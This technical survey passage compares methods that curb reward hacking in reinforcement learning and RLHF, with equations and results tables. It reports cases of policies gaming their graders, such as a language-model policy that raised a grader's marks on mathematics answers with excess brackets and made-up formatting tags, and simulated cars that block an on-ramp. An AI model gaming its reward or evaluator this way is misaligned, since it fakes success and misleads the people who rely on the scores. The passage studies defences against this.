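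Several corrections to a reward function will usually fit the same comparison. Suppose the hand-written reward for a traffic simulation gives 12 to a run in which autonomous cars block an on-ramp and 8 to a run in which they let other drivers merge, but a judge prefers the second run. Lowering the first score by 6 or raising the second by 6 would fit this preference equally well. Lowering the first score removes the incentive to block the ramp, while raising the second might create a new behaviour for the policy to exploit.

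The loss therefore adds two terms to the usual one for preferences:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\, \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[ g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2 \big] + \lambda_2\, \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[ g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2 \big]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a trajectory. The first added term discourages any change where the hand-written reward already agrees with the judge. Where they disagree, the second term discourages changes to the better trajectory's reward, so the fit mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. The weights on both terms shrink over the rounds, so later comparisons can override these assumptions.

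The researchers tested the method with PPO on traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdown rules and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. They used a program to supply the comparisons, averaged three runs, and rescaled the true return so that 0 was the reference policy's result and 1 was the result of training on the true reward. After two rounds of repair, the method scored well above every alternative in three tasks, and in traffic control it matched the 2017 approach of learning a reward from scratch. No alternative beat it in any task after the first round of comparisons. Without the two added terms, results were worse and less stable in all four tasks.

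A repaired reward can still contain errors that the policy hasn't yet exploited. In the insulin task, the true return eventually fell when the researchers trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair. They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judges who compare trajectories by regret, and comparisons between all the trajectories that the two policies can produce. The experiments used comparisons of whole episodes, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task. A program can add up the rewards over an episode that long, but a person would find it hard to judge.

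### Limiting the states that the policy visits

Because small changes in actions add up over an episode, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the change in the visitation distribution instead of the change in actions. They define a reasonable proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under a base policy, and this definition helps explain why the limit works.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages over the base policy's visits, and let $\rho$ be their correlation, which must be positive. The predicted reward then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has variance $1 - \rho^2$. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ be the old and new visitation distributions, scaled to sum to 1, and measure the change between them by

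$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \mu_0(s,a) \left( \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1 \right)^2$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average remainder can't rise by more than $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. So

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho} \left( \text{predicted gain} - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\, \chi^2} \right)$$

With a correlation of 0.9, a predicted gain of 0.8 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true gain is at least 0.40. If the correlation drops to 0.5, or if $\chi^2$ rises to 4, the lower bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

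A penalty on visited states and actions did much better than one on action probabilities in the insulin task. The researchers also tested their approach on a language model trained from human feedback. But the reference policy has to be reasonably good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the best-performing of these penalties with weaker reference policies. Some of them imitated a few expert demonstrations, and the one for the grid world watered only some of the tomatoes. Targeted comparisons gave better results, and the team concluded that the reference policies weren't good enough for any of the penalties to succeed. Staying close to the states and actions that a poor policy visits also rules out much of the behaviour that would improve on it.

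### Favouring broad peaks in predicted reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate without tying it to a starting point. They add a penalty on the size of the policy gradient:

$$J_{\hat r}(\theta) - \kappa\, \big\| \nabla_\theta J_{\hat r}(\theta) \big\|^2$$

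where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\kappa$ for the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, but it grows quickly around a narrow one. The penalty therefore steers training towards broad peaks, where small changes to the weights barely affect the predicted return.

The argument for broad peaks assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar actions. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model puts them 3 apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 95.3 percent of the time, while the true rate is at most 62.2 percent. The expected cross-entropy loss on this pair then exceeds its minimum by at least

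$$2\,(0.953 - 0.622)^2 \approx 0.22$$

A policy on a narrow peak often produces such pairs, so the reward model must be inaccurate for that policy. A policy on a broad peak rarely produces them.

To estimate the penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. In one set-up, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

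The researchers used a variant of GRPO that makes one update per batch. They trained models of three sizes to follow instructions, using a reward model fitted to preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. The table shows how often that same model preferred the trained policy's answers to reference answers:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
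| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Because GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preferences and the final judgements, the test can't reveal errors in its own taste.

Another experiment used a firmer measure of success. A small language model marked answers to school mathematics problems, and the researchers checked the policy's accuracy separately. The policy could still exploit this judge, although it was not a reward model fitted to comparisons. Without a penalty, the policy learned to raise its marks by adding excess brackets and made-up formatting tags. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved 20.7 percent of the problems without a penalty, 24.2 percent with a reference penalty and 41.0 percent with the gradient penalty.

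The gradient penalty does not protect against a broad peak in the learned reward that is in the wrong place. If the reward model overrates spinning by the same amount over a wide range of speeds, Hopper's policy can settle in that range, where the gradient is small. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not observe it in their experiments. Their theory assumes a policy that draws continuous actions from a bell curve of fixed width. That assumption fits a robot like Hopper better than a language model, but all of their experiments were on text.

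### Moving the reference during training

The resets in the table above replace the reference policy with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals, which lets the policy move further from the original reference. According to the tilt formula, $k$ stages with penalty weight $\beta$ lead to the same policy as a single stage with weight $\beta/k$. If a fixed reference policy were always safer, resets should increase exploitation, and at best they should match a weaker fixed penalty.

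On summaries of Reddit posts, they did better in three of four cases. The figures show how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary:

| Policy | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

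Ackermann and colleagues also tried weaker fixed penalties on the smaller Pythia model, and none matched the resets. This suggests that resets do more than let the policy move farther.

Their explanation is that resets lead training to broader peaks. At the start of each stage, the predicted reward rises quickly and the gradient grows. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, random changes to the weights reduce the predicted return less, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next stage therefore starts in a region where the reward model is more reliable. The tilt formula leaves this out because it describes a policy that can set every answer's probability separately. A neural network with shared weights can reach similar predicted rewards in different ways, some of which exploit narrow errors more than others.

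The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the gradient and accuracy change together in a run with the smaller Pythia model, which doesn't establish that one causes the other. Resets also did slightly worse than a fixed reference in two of the three instruction-following tests. The summary results show that a fixed reference isn't always safer, but resets don't limit the total drift, and a longer series of them could still take the policy past the peak in true reward.

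These experiments also do not show that TRPO's step constraint protects against exploitation of the reward model's errors. Resetting the reference policy at every update would give a penalty version of that constraint, but Ackermann and colleagues found that each stage between resets had to continue after the predicted reward had stopped rising. TRPO takes its next step from the new policy without waiting in this way.

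### Training directly on clip comparisons

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) removes the reward model. Its algorithm learns from short clips that may begin in different situations, as the 2017 clips did. DPO, by contrast, was designed for whole answers to the same prompt.

The program cuts several trajectories from the current policy into clips and pairs the clips at random. Judges compare each pair several times. If 35 of 50 answers favour the first clip, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimated difference of $D = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The update makes the actions in the first clip more likely in proportion to $D$, or less likely if $D$ is negative. PPO-style clipping limits how far the update moves the policy from the one that produced the clips.

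The method assumes that judges also consider what the current policy would go on to do after the clip ends. They may misjudge this by up to $\nu$. If the true reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and the judges watch $N$ steps in total, cut into clips of $L$ steps, the error in the estimated return is, with probability at least $1 - p$, no more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/p)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1} \nu$$

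Longer clips reduce the second term because the judge has to guess less about the future, but they increase the first term because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a clip of 50 steps still leaves 78 percent of the judge's error about the future.

The researchers tested the algorithm on three simulated robots, Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, with clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps. They compared it with three other methods that have no reward model, averaging 100 runs per setting. With the longest episodes, the algorithm outperformed all three alternatives on every robot for at least one clip length. They also trained a 6-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text. On this task, the algorithm consistently beat an online version of DPO and performed about as well as P3O, which compares whole texts.

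Removing the reward model eliminates the first part of the error described earlier, $\hat r - h$. There is no longer a network to overrate unfamiliar speeds or give unvisited rooms false peaks, and a judge sees every new behaviour before the policy trains on it. The second part, $h - r$, remains, so if people prefer a hand in front of the camera to a failed grasp, this algorithm learns the trick directly from their choices.

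The experiments don't measure how much this reduces exploitation, because none of the methods tested uses a reward model. In the robot tasks, the comparisons came from the true reward, and the program valued what followed each clip using the actual later rewards instead of an estimate. In the text task, a toxicity classifier provided both the comparisons and the final scores, so the results wouldn't show whether the policy had exploited the classifier's errors.

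The algorithm also needs far more feedback. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step clips, the robot set-up implies 2,250 pairs per update and 50 answers for each pair. Over 100 updates, this comes to about 11 million answers, compared with 700 in the 2017 robot runs. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest a learned preference model as a cheaper source of answers, but that could bring back the errors the method avoids.

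### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it needs | Error it addresses | Optimiser and task | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with lowest or discounted score | Several reward models | Overrating that differs between models | Best-of-$n$, PPO; instructions | Text only |
| Regret correction | A stronger evaluator for tuning | Errors that leave the best answers near the top | GRPO; chat | Text only |
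| Refitting with hidden states | Access to the policy's internal states | A reward model that lags behind the policy | RLOO, GRPO; chat, summaries | Text only |
| Targeted comparisons | A hand-written reward, a reference policy, new labels | Behaviour that the policy has found and the reward overrates | PPO; traffic, insulin, pandemic, grid world | Simulated control, no robots |
| Visitation limit | A good reference policy | Drift into states where the reward is unreliable | PPO; insulin and other simulations, language model training | Simulated control (no robots) and text |
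| Gradient penalty | A second gradient per update | Narrow false peaks | GRPO variant; instructions, mathematics | Text only |
| Reference resets | Long training between resets | Narrow false peaks | GRPO variant; summaries, instructions | Text only |
| SP3O | Comparisons throughout training | Errors in fitting and extrapolating a reward | Its own clipped update; movement, detoxification | Simulated robots and text |

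Most of these remedies could be added to TRPO, but the way it chooses its step size would change their effect. TRPO rescales every update to its full KL limit, so lowering all scores with an ensemble would not make the policy more cautious. The ensemble would help only by changing which actions score best. A gradient penalty would have to change the direction of the update, because TRPO discards its length.
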